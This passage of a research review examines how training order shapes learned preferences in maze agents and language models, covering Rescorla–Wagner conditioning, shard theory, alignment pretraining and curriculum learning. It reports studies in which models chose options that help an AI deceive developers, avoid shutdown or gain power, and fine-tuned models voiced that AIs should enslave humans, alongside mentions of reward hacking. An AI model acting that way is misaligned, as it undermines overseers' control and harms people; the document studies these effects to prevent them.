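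| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

After the first stage in the top row, a black cross is already worth 1 because the agent values crosses. The shortfall is only 1, so cross and black each gain 0.5. Red keeps its value of 1 because no red object appears in the second stage. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, this agent picks the red one 62% of the time, although it trained on black more recently. An agent trained in the reverse order picks the black one just as often.

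If the second goal had been a black ring, the two goals would have shared no features. Black and ring would have split the full shortfall of 2, and all four features would have ended at 1 in either order. One rule therefore reproduces four effects: first-stage values persist, a repeated feature grows stronger, its new partner gains only a weak value, and order matters only for goals that overlap.

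The real features aren't equally strong. Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the latents' starting value to the agents' observed choices, using 57 constants shared by all 298 agents. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 each for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. These strengths act as learning rates, so an agent trained on a red diamond learns more about red than about diamonds. Training on one feature can also change the value of another. Training on diamonds raises the value of filled circles, while training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

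Putting the published constants into the projection formula gives the model's account of the red diamond and the red cross, with 0 standing for an object the agent is as likely to reach as to leave alone:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

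An earlier stage of red diamonds cuts the value of crosses from 1.63 to 0.28, which fits what happened to the real agent. In both training orders, the agent should also favour the shape it learned first. When offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent in the second row should go to the diamond about 61% of the time, and the agent in the third row should go to the cross about 73% of the time.

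Distractors change the direction of learning. The latents now move towards the goal's features and away from the distractor's:

$$\nabla_w J \;\propto\; (1 - p_g)\, S^{T}\phi_g \;-\; p_d\, S^{T}\phi_d$$

Here $p_g$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities of ending at the goal and at the distractor. In the simple case from earlier, the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. At the start, the agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither, so $p_g$ and $p_d$ are both one third. In relative terms, the first step changes the value of red by 1/3, cross by 2/3 and ring by −1/3. Without the ring, red and cross would have risen equally. The distractor shifts value to cross, the one feature that separates the goal from the distractor, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

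### The likeness to animal conditioning

Brown and Young note how closely their model resembles one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. In that model, a cue such as a noise or a light has an associative strength $V_i$, and each trial changes the strength of every cue present:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\, \beta\, \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

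Here $\lambda$ is the maximum strength that the reward or shock can support, the sum runs over all the cues on that trial, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The bracketed term is a single error shared by all the cues, and it corresponds to the shortfall in the mazes. In Kamin's blocking experiment, the noise's strength had already reached $\lambda$ when the light appeared, so the error was zero and the light gained almost no strength.

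Blocking in the mazes is only partial, because an agent's first goal always has two features, which split the value between them. When black crosses follow red ones, cross already supplies half of the target value, and cross and black share the other half. Under the simple rule, a designer could get closer to full blocking by adding stages. If blue crosses followed the red and black ones, cross would start the third stage at 1.5 and rise to 1.75, while blue would gain only 0.25. Each new colour would gain half as much as the one before, and the agent would end up caring almost entirely about crosses. Brown and Young trained no sequences of more than two stages, so this remains a prediction.

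The comparison also makes the persistence of old goals seem less surprising. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, an animal that keeps meeting a cue without its outcome gradually loses the association, since $\lambda$ is then zero and the error is negative, but a cue that never appears keeps its strength. In the sequences without distractors, the old goals were absent, so no error could reduce their value. These sequences therefore can't show how long a preference would last in an agent that kept going to blue diamonds and getting no reward.

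Pearce and Hall (1980) relay a division of theories of blocking in animals into two families. The first includes Kamin's own theory, partly formalised by Rescorla and Wagner, that an outcome stops supporting new learning once the animal fully expects it. In the second, the cue becomes ineffective. The weak value of crosses after a stage of red diamonds could similarly mean that red left no error to learn from, or that the network had become worse at learning about crosses, as in plasticity loss. Brown and Young consider their findings consistent with both explanations.

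A third stage could test whether the agent failed to value crosses only because pursuing red produced no error, or also because earlier training had changed its network. Suppose an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses returns to mazes with red crosses, but with a red ring added as a distractor. Pursuing red can now lead it to the ring, so it again has an error to learn from. If the missing error was the only obstacle, the agent should learn to value crosses about as fast as an untrained one. If it learns much more slowly, the network has changed.

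Later theories of conditioning treat a combination of cues as more than the sum of its parts, and there is a hint of this in the maze results. Brown and Young tried a version of their model in which a pair of features, such as red and cross together, could have its own value. This version made better predictions for agents held out of the fitting than an otherwise similar version without pair values. The full model, which has spillover between features but no pair values, still did better than either. Nobody has tested a version with both spillover and pair values.

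### How much depends on the order

Brown and Young removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones matter. They measured how far each version's predicted probabilities were from the observed ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The last column shows the results of a harder test, in which they fitted the constants to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

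| Version | All agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values could score below 0.125 on all agents. The full model covers 89% of the distance from uninformed guessing to that limit. Ignoring the order of the goals reduces this to 88%, while ignoring the first stage reduces it to 67%. Knowing an agent's past goals therefore helps a great deal in predicting its choices, but knowing which came first adds little on average.

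Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but explain a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. The average probably understates how much order matters in the sequences where it should matter. Of the 108 agents without distractors, 12 had only one stage, 8 trained on the same object twice, and 48 had two goals with nothing in common. Under the simple rule, reversing the stages could make much difference only for the remaining 40.

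Even for those, ignoring the order causes only a small error. If the simple rule has to satisfy the red cross and the black cross at the same time, it settles at 0.67 for red, 1.33 for cross and 0.67 for black. Each number is within about 0.33 of its value under either order. The full model has a clearer lead in the last column, which is arguably the fairer comparison, because constants fitted to one-stage agents can't have adapted to anything that happens in a sequence.

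The projection rule may also underestimate the effects of order, because it divides a shortfall in fixed proportions, however much value each feature already has. In the equations that Kleinman and colleagues derived for networks with several layers, the pathway that is ahead learns faster and takes nearly everything. The maze agents' networks also have several layers. If the same competition occurs in them, order would have larger effects than the model predicts in sequences where features overlap.

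Chance is harder to rule out because Brown and Young trained each sequence from a single seed. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained over 1,000 agents and found that the seed alone can change whether an agent prefers colour or shape. Brown and Young reply that their many related sequences serve much the same purpose as extra seeds. This is a reasonable defence of the persistence result, which is an average over many sequences, but a weaker one for individual cases such as the blue diamond and the red cross, which are each a single run.

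The 96 two-stage agents are also not fully independent, because they were copied from the same 12 agents. Only three of those 12 had trained on crosses. If one of the three happened to develop an unusually strong preference for crosses, all eight of its copies started their second stage with that preference.

All the agents used PPO, the same convolutional network and the same kind of maze, and all the stages were equally long. Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to the network's architecture, and consider agents that choose actions by their estimated value, such as the Deep Q Network, an important case to test next. They also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of old values and conspicuous features. Because they measured choices, their results concern revealed preference. They didn't examine whether the critic's estimates for blue diamonds persisted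 through the second stage along with the preference.

### Shard theory and the claim of path dependence

Well before these experiments, some alignment researchers had argued that an agent's values depend heavily on its training history. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can alter how the model acts in unfamiliar situations, and early interventions can be especially powerful.

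High path dependence is one of the main claims of shard theory, a research programme that the overview *Shard Theory* describes as an attempt to explain how an agent's reinforcement schedule determines the values it learns. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first developed the theory for people. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their account, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that reinforcement builds and certain situations activate. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. After enough repetitions, the person has something like a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are involved. The person ends up caring about the friend rather than the reward signal in the brain.

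Early experience matters in this account because existing shards influence what the agent does next, and so what gets reinforced next. In an extreme case, an agent starts out expecting no reward from any route and always takes the one that looks best. Once a route yields a reward, the agent will follow it forever and never find out whether another would have yielded more. Shard theorists also claim that the network's architecture matters relatively little to the values that form, and that trainers could learn to choose a schedule of rewards that reliably produces the values they want.

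The maze results support a modest version of path dependence. Agents that finished by training on the same goal for 3 million moves made different choices because of what they had learned before. But replacing half of an agent's training is a large change, so this doesn't establish the stronger claim that small details matter. Reversing two stages comes closest to testing that claim, because it changes only the order of the training. Reversal had a marked effect when the goals overlapped and no strong effect when they didn't.

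One objection to shard theory is that broad training should remove such leftover preferences. A feature that accompanies the reward in one task will fail to do so in another, and the more tasks an agent trains on, the fewer misleading features fit them all. Training would favour agents that pursue the reward itself, or something very close to it, whatever they learned first. These experiments can't test this objection, because in a maze with a single object an old preference doesn't hurt the agent's performance. A test would need a second stage in which the agent's old goal is present and going to it wastes time. The setup from the distractor experiments could be used for this, and the model predicts that the old preference would weaken.

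Another objection is that values might depend unpredictably on the training path, in which case nobody could choose a schedule in advance to produce the values they want. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, give some reason for concern. They solve the problem by combining waves of several frequencies, and networks trained on the same data with different random seeds learned different frequencies, and even different numbers of frequencies.

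The maze results are encouraging evidence that an agent's preferences can be predicted from its training history. With constants fitted only to one-stage agents, the model predicted the preferences of two-stage agents about twice as well as uninformed guessing, as measured by divergence. With constants fitted to all the data, it identified the preferred outcome in 87.71% of the clear cases. Shard theorists hope for this kind of formula, which derives a set of preferences from a training history. So far, though, it covers only two-stage sequences of coloured shapes, and with one seed per sequence it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

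Variation between seeds is easy to confuse with path dependence. Nearly every seed might lead to the same values under the usual training, even if a brief, deliberate change early on would lead the agent to different values. Stable results across seeds would therefore not refute shard theory, nor would unstable results confirm it. Brown and Young varied the training history but not the seed, so their data can't show which has more influence.

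These results don't support the claim about architecture. Testing it would take more than one type of network, and the dominance of crosses and the weakness of black suggest that what a network detects easily has a large effect on what it comes to value. The mazes also reveal little about shards. The theory has no precise definition of a shard and no agreed procedure for finding one inside a network. A shard is supposed to be active in some situations and inactive in others, but the ten-number model gives each feature the same value in every situation. That was enough to predict most choices, though every situation was a small maze with two objects.

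The mazes also leave out the mechanism that shard theorists rely on most, in which an agent's preferences affect its later experience. When the only object in a maze is a red cross, an agent that seeks red and an agent that seeks crosses take much the same route and collect the same data. If the maze still contained blue diamonds, an agent that had earlier learned to seek them would keep going back to them. The preference could maintain itself if those visits were sometimes rewarded, but if they never were, the visits would produce the evidence needed to correct it.

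## The timing of value-related training in language models

A maze agent starts with random weights and learns about crosses only by running into them. A language model learns from hundreds of billions of words of text, including text about honesty, greed and obedience, before anyone trains it to be an assistant. When it first receives a reward, it can already describe what an honest person or a liar would do. Training it to be honest therefore largely strengthens something it can already produce.

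### What each stage is for

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.3.

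In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models in the usual sequence. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text, and *midtraining* added 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated 2.15 million example conversations, and ended with training on 270,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, with rewards from human raters, other models or automatic checks.

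Developers have mostly relied on post-training to shape values, but models already have leanings after pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave their pretrained model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which would help an AI to deceive its developers, avoid shutdown or gain power. When told it was an AI, the model chose that option 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the researchers removed most text about AI from the training data.

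These experiments measure something close to revealed preference, one of the three senses of "value". Next-token prediction involves no reward or critic. Even GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, replaces the critic by comparing several attempts at the same task. But the choices in these experiments are usually hypothetical, and researchers often infer them from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B. A model may pick the honest option in a hypothetical choice and act differently when it has a task to finish.

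### Experience without reward

Adding a training stage just before reinforcement learning can improve the final result, at least for skills. Language agents, which use a language model to operate websites or software tools, usually begin by imitating expert demonstrations, so they don't see what other actions would have led to. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes a stage in which they do. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes several actions of its own, carries them out and records the consequences, such as an error message after an invalid date, without anyone scoring the results.

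In one version, the model trains to predict these consequences and then imitates the experts. In the other, it writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better than its own, and trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. Across eight environments, both versions beat plain imitation with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the largest of these models succeeded 47.3% of the time after imitation alone, 58.6% after the first version, and 58.2% after the second.

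Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on WebShop, the household text game ALFWorld, and SearchQA, a search-based question-answering task, using the same settings and number of steps for every starting model. The models with early experience finished higher on all three benchmarks. Their lead sometimes grew and sometimes shrank during reinforcement learning, but it never reversed.

All these scores measure competence. In one of the paper's sample explanations, a $30 shirt is rejected because the customer's budget is $20, and a model that learns from this becomes better at following instructions. Success rates don't measure whether the model would avoid wasting the customer's money if nobody had mentioned a budget, which is a question about values.

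### When safety lessons begin

Researchers have tested whether changing when value-related text enters pretraining affects a model's values. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. In its most successful method, a reward model scores the training text and the language model learns to predict text given its score, so a developer can later request high-scoring text. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. It also satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, in which the model first learns bad behaviour and then has to unlearn it.

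That result favours starting before fine-tuning but doesn't show how early. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on safe text. Afterwards, the training data also included harmful web text that had been treated in one of three ways: some came with an explanation of the danger, some was turned into requests paired with refusals, and some carried a warning tag. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced these treatments, includes instructions for rewriting a harmful page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is troubling.

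With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, both before and after instruction tuning. The model that never saw harmful material was the least safe before instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. The models that started at 20% held up best. But starting at 0% was best with a generation method that discards continuations where the model predicts the warning tag, presumably because those models had the most practice with the tag.

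An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that the results don't simply improve with quantity, which suggests that timing matters too. The evidence for a best start time is still weak, because each start time may have been tested on only one pretrained model. The five seeds they report seem to vary only the sampling of answers, since the results show no spread when answers are generated without sampling.

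### The last one percent

Tice and colleagues compared later starting points. They generated two matching sets of documents, such as news articles and research papers, about AIs that face a high-stakes choice and behave well in one set and badly in the other. They added one set or the other throughout training, only during midtraining, or only in a final stage covering the last 1% of tokens before post-training. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model chose the bad option when tested after post-training with no system prompt (standing instructions to an assistant).

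| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AIs | throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs | midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs | last 1% | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Badly behaved AIs | throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Badly behaved AIs | midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Badly behaved AIs | last 1% | 73.5 | 45.7 |

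The documents added latest in training had the strongest immediate effect, but post-training undid more of it. During post-training, bad choices rose by 4 points in the model trained on documents about good AIs throughout, by 18 in the midtraining model and by 14 in the last-1% model. Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion captures most of the benefit. The last-1% model supports this well, since it kept 19.7 of the 21.7 points that the full schedule gained over training without the documents. The midtraining model kept only about half of that gain, or about four-fifths with the most favourable system prompt.

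These differences aren't purely about timing, because the full schedule used roughly eleven times as many of the special documents. The model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout ended up choosing better than the model with no added documents, so early documents didn't simply instil the behaviour they described. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. That would also fit the results of Sam and colleagues, whose model did poorly after being completely shielded from such exposure.

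To see what survived further fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models still made bad choices about as often as they had at the end of post-training. This is slightly surprising, because earlier work by Ji and colleagues, summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), found that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. If that finding applied here, the models should have drifted back towards their pretrained leanings.

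### The same text, early or late

The cleanest comparison of timing comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), which inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of a written constitution, as the future assistant might. One model was trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining. Another was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining, when the documents were repeated as context but only the reflections counted toward the loss. The same set of tokens therefore contributed to the loss for both models.

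All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. Minder and colleagues measured the models' priorities using moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, which favours truthfulness, or hide them so that patients keep the drug, which favours care. The researchers used many such choices to compute an Elo score for each of 16 values, much as Brown and Young did for coloured shapes.

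The model that started early ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The midtraining model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the models trained without reflections. The early model also chose risky options less often than the midtraining model. The gap was about 4 percentage points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), midtraining worked at least as well as starting early.

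This is good evidence that timing can affect a model's priorities and not just its style. It's too soon to say that the advantage will keep growing, because only two sizes were tested and the larger model was also trained on more data. The early values also depended on later training. The fine-tuning conversations expressed the same constitution in the same first-person voice, and the benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues used conversations that didn't match.

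Tice and colleagues found much less advantage in starting early, even though they gave the full schedule more documents. The tests may explain part of the difference. Their documents showed AIs making the same kind of choices that were tested, which a model can probably learn late in training. The reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, and a model had to generalize from them to a different sort of dilemma.

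### A narrow stage with broad effects

A small amount of specialised training at the end can change a model's general character, which is evidence that early training isn't decisive. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for new requests more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

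Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. An assistant that adds security flaws without telling the user looks malicious, and a model that learns to write as that assistant may take on its other traits. Related studies have found internal features that correspond to a "toxic persona" and become stronger during this kind of fine-tuning.

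The effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had only been pretrained. Stopping the fine-tuning early wouldn't be a simple remedy, because in a 32-billion-parameter model the harmful tendency became distinguishable after about 40 training steps and kept growing while the model was still improving at the coding task.

The models that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on stories of well-behaved AIs also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and no pretraining mixture was consistently safer. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a more targeted defence on a 70-billion-parameter model. It first trained the model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that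 learning to reward hack wouldn't then imply a bad character. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

These results rule out a strong version of the claim that early training dominates, but early training still plays an important role. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code can lead a model to express opinions about enslaving humans only if it already associates the two, and pretraining is the obvious source of that association. The late change is also easy to weaken. Betley and colleagues cite work in which further training on a small number of harmless examples, even from another narrow field, notably reduced the misalignment.

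### When a few examples settle the question

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a language version of the red-cross problem. A model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest ship. In the fine-tuning examples, both approaches lead to the same choice. Before fine-tuning, the researchers midtrained two copies of a model with about 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens. One copy was trained on text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other on text about dispatchers who maximise profit.

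When the two motives later pointed to different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The earlier documents had determined which motive each copy favoured, which the fine-tuning had left open. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

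In the work that Betley and colleagues cite on mixing good and bad code, at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure to produce emergent misalignment. For the shipping model, a far smaller share was enough, probably because the other 98% of its examples fitted both motives and so didn't counteract the 164. The CoinRun agents were similarly sensitive to a small share of levels with the coin moved. But timing may not be the main reason the examples had more effect than the documents, since only the examples had the same format as the test.

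The documents also had only a weak effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven charter rules. On the other two, the model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy midtrained on unrelated text. Examples would have had to supply most of the missing behaviour. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the publicly known ones in the study.

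The type of later training also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest ship anyway. The large model that had switched to profit after 164 examples still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as the copy that followed the charter.

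## How to test whether staging made the difference

Suppose a designer trains an agent in four stages of a million moves each. The pictures are heavily blurred at first, then moderately, then slightly, and finally sharp. Offered a blue cross and a red ring, the finished agent goes to the ring. Early blur may have taught it to rely on colour. But an agent trained only on sharp pictures might also have gone to the ring, and the same schedule with another seed might have produced an agent that goes to the cross. To find out whether the blur mattered, the designer has to train more agents.

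### The comparison agents

Each agent in the table below takes the same choice test as the staged agents. If the staged agents choose differently from one of these agents, that rules out the explanation in the last column of its row.

| Comparison agent | Training | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only, short | 1 million moves with sharp pictures | The last stage produces the preference by itself |
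| Final task only, full length | 4 million moves with sharp pictures | The staged agent just had more practice |
| All stages mixed | 4 million moves, with a random level of blur in each episode | Seeing blurred pictures is enough, whenever they come |
| Reversed order | 4 million moves, from sharp to heavily blurred | Any steady change has the same effect |
| Random order | The four stages in a random sequence | Any division into stages has the same effect |

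The mixed comparison isolates timing best, because the agent sees the same kinds of picture in the same amounts as the staged agent. In the reversed comparison, an agent that ends on heavy blur is out of practice with sharp pictures when it takes the test, so its choices could reflect what it saw last rather than first. Giving every group the same extra stage of sharp pictures at the end would reduce this problem. Random order is only useful with three or more stages, since two stages can only be run in the original order or reversed.

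Two agents that make the same number of moves may still get different data, because an agent's choices determine what it sees. Even if a designer reruns a teacher program's levels in shuffled order, the second agent will take its own routes and collect different pictures. Matching the data is easier with language models, because the training text doesn't depend on what the model does. Minder and colleagues could therefore train their early and late models on the same reflections.

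A fair test also puts equal effort into staged and ordinary training. If a designer tries ten staged schedules, keeps the best and compares it with one ordinary run, the staged run could come out ahead by luck alone.

### What else the designer could have done

A schedule can pass all these tests and still be a poor use of the designer's time. Suppose the designer wants an agent that goes to crosses of any colour, but every training maze contains only a red cross.

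Specifying the reward better is one alternative, but it doesn't help here. Changing the rule from "1 for a red cross" to "1 for any cross and −1 for any ring" leaves every reward in training the same, because the agent never meets a blue cross or a ring there. A better specification helps when the formula itself rewards the wrong thing, as when a bonus makes it worthwhile to spin beside the target.

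Adding blue crosses and red rings to some of the mazes directly addresses the ambiguity. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference. But the designer first has to notice the ambiguity and be able to build the mazes.

A reward learned from human comparisons is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. But if all the clips come from mazes with only a red cross, people's judgements fit "go to red things" as well as "go to crosses", so the reward model could learn either rule. Clips with a blue cross and a red ring would distinguish the two, but in this example a designer who had such mazes could simply reward crosses in them.

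Staging might work without any mazes that separate the two goals. In the blocking example, an early grey stage moved all the value to shape even though the goal was always a red cross. But the designer needs such mazes anyway to check whether the schedule worked, and could train on some of them instead of staging. Staging therefore looks most attractive when situations that separate the goals are easy to test a few times but too rare, expensive or dangerous to train on.

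A fair trial would compare staging with all three alternatives, giving each the same number of moves and the same hours of human work, and then test all the agents on mazes they had not seen. None of the agent experiments described so far makes this full comparison.

### Easy first, hard first or in no order

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) dates the first comparison of training orders to 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart with or without a curriculum. It describes the gains from curricula in machine learning as usually modest.

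Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image networks to find out when the order of training examples matters. They scored each picture's difficulty by how consistently networks classified it when it wasn't in their training data. A *pacing function* set how many pictures a network could train on at each point. For example, one function allowed 20% of the pictures for the first 80% of training and all of them afterward.

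The experiment combined each of 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. In the random version, the pool of pictures grew at the same pace, but pictures were added regardless of difficulty. Comparing it with the other two versions therefore separates the effect of order from the effect of starting with a small pool.

Wu and colleagues ran each of 180 schedules with three seeds, so the best schedule could have looked good by luck. Suppose that the results of single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Averages of three runs then have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be about 0.8 points above the true mean, even if all the schedules are useless. To allow for this, they did 540 ordinary runs, split them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as a baseline.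 No schedule beat it by a statistically significant margin on the standard tasks, and random order did as well as easiest first.

Order did help in two conditions. With training cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, starting with easy pictures improved accuracy. At 352 steps, random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small pool of pictures. Starting with easy pictures also helped by a wide margin with 20% to 80% of the labels scrambled. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled pictures throughout training. That benefit came from choosing better data, and a network trained on the same selection without staging might have gained as much.

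Easy-first training may have added so little partly because it hardly changed the order in which networks learned the pictures. That order was fairly consistent even when the data were shuffled, though presenting hard pictures first did change it.

Experiments with language models have since given similar results. BabyLM is a series of competitions to train a language model on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child typically encounters by age 13. In the first round, in 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, such as putting short sentences or common words first. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement.

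*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used a regression to estimate how each approach related to a model's score. Using a curriculum was associated with a score 3.6 points lower (p = 0.055), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 5.5% of the time if curricula made no difference. Using a new training objective was associated with a score 4.5 points higher. The teams chose their own methods, so the regression can't show what a particular model would have scored without its curriculum.

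Mueller and colleagues also found that models trained with more computation scored higher. In the third round, the organisers capped the number of words a model could process, counting repeats, at 100 million in the smallest track and a billion in the others. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that curricula were again the most popular approach, but that the most effective entries changed the model's architecture or how it was trained.

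Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result for curricula in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They sorted documents by *influence* rather than by a human idea of difficulty. A document has high influence when training on it would change the model's weights in a similar way to training on other documents. They trained 84 models, one for each combination of two architectures, three datasets and 14 schedules. Some schedules beat shuffled text by more than 10 percentage points with RoBERTa, but the gains were smaller with Llama, and some schedules made it perform worse.

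Neither rising nor falling influence was reliably better. Alternating blocks of high- and low-influence documents also raised a RoBERTa model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 BabyLM data. If opposite orders help about equally, the cause is probably something they share, such as grouping similar documents together. An unlucky shuffled baseline run could also inflate all the gains, and with one run per combination there is no way to check. The schedules also require training an extra model, since Schoenegger and colleagues first had to train one on shuffled text to measure influence.

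*Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* (Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot, 2025) found that some curricula helped with reading tasks, but most of the improvement came from training on a cleaner subset of the text. A compact curriculum-trained model was among the top entries in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), but a ranking can't show how much the curriculum contributed.

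All these studies measured skill, and their training data largely determined the right answers. Kleinman and colleagues found that early training had a lasting effect on a linear network's answers only where the later data didn't determine them. Training data also leaves the answers undetermined for a maze agent that has only ever seen red crosses. The disappointing record of curricula therefore doesn't settle whether training order affects preferences.

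### Score, choice or critic

A free-choice test can separate agents that collect the same reward but pursue different goals, although its results need calibration. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time because it happened to be in the way. In these mazes, an agent that wants only one of two objects will reach it first in about 80% of episodes, so a researcher who expected 100% would underestimate its preference.

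They also recorded the length of each episode. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. When an agent chooses two objects equally often, episode length helps distinguish whether it goes directly to them or wanders into them by chance.

Researchers can examine an agent's critic to learn what its predictions depend on, without offering the agent a choice. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) did this with PPO agents that had to find food in a simulated field. Each agent saw the field in first-person images of 160 × 120 pixels. Its *satiety*, the opposite of hunger, fell steadily from a maximum of 100, and the agent died when it reached 0. Ten kinds of object changed satiety by between −25 and +50 points. The agent's reward at each moment was its current satiety.

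The researchers compared four kinds of network. Two were *feedforward*, so they responded only to the current input, and two were *recurrent*, so they had some memory of earlier input. One network of each type also received the agent's satiety as an extra input. They then tried to predict the critic's estimates from two quantities, the agent's satiety and the time until it next ate. The measure of success was the share of variance explained:

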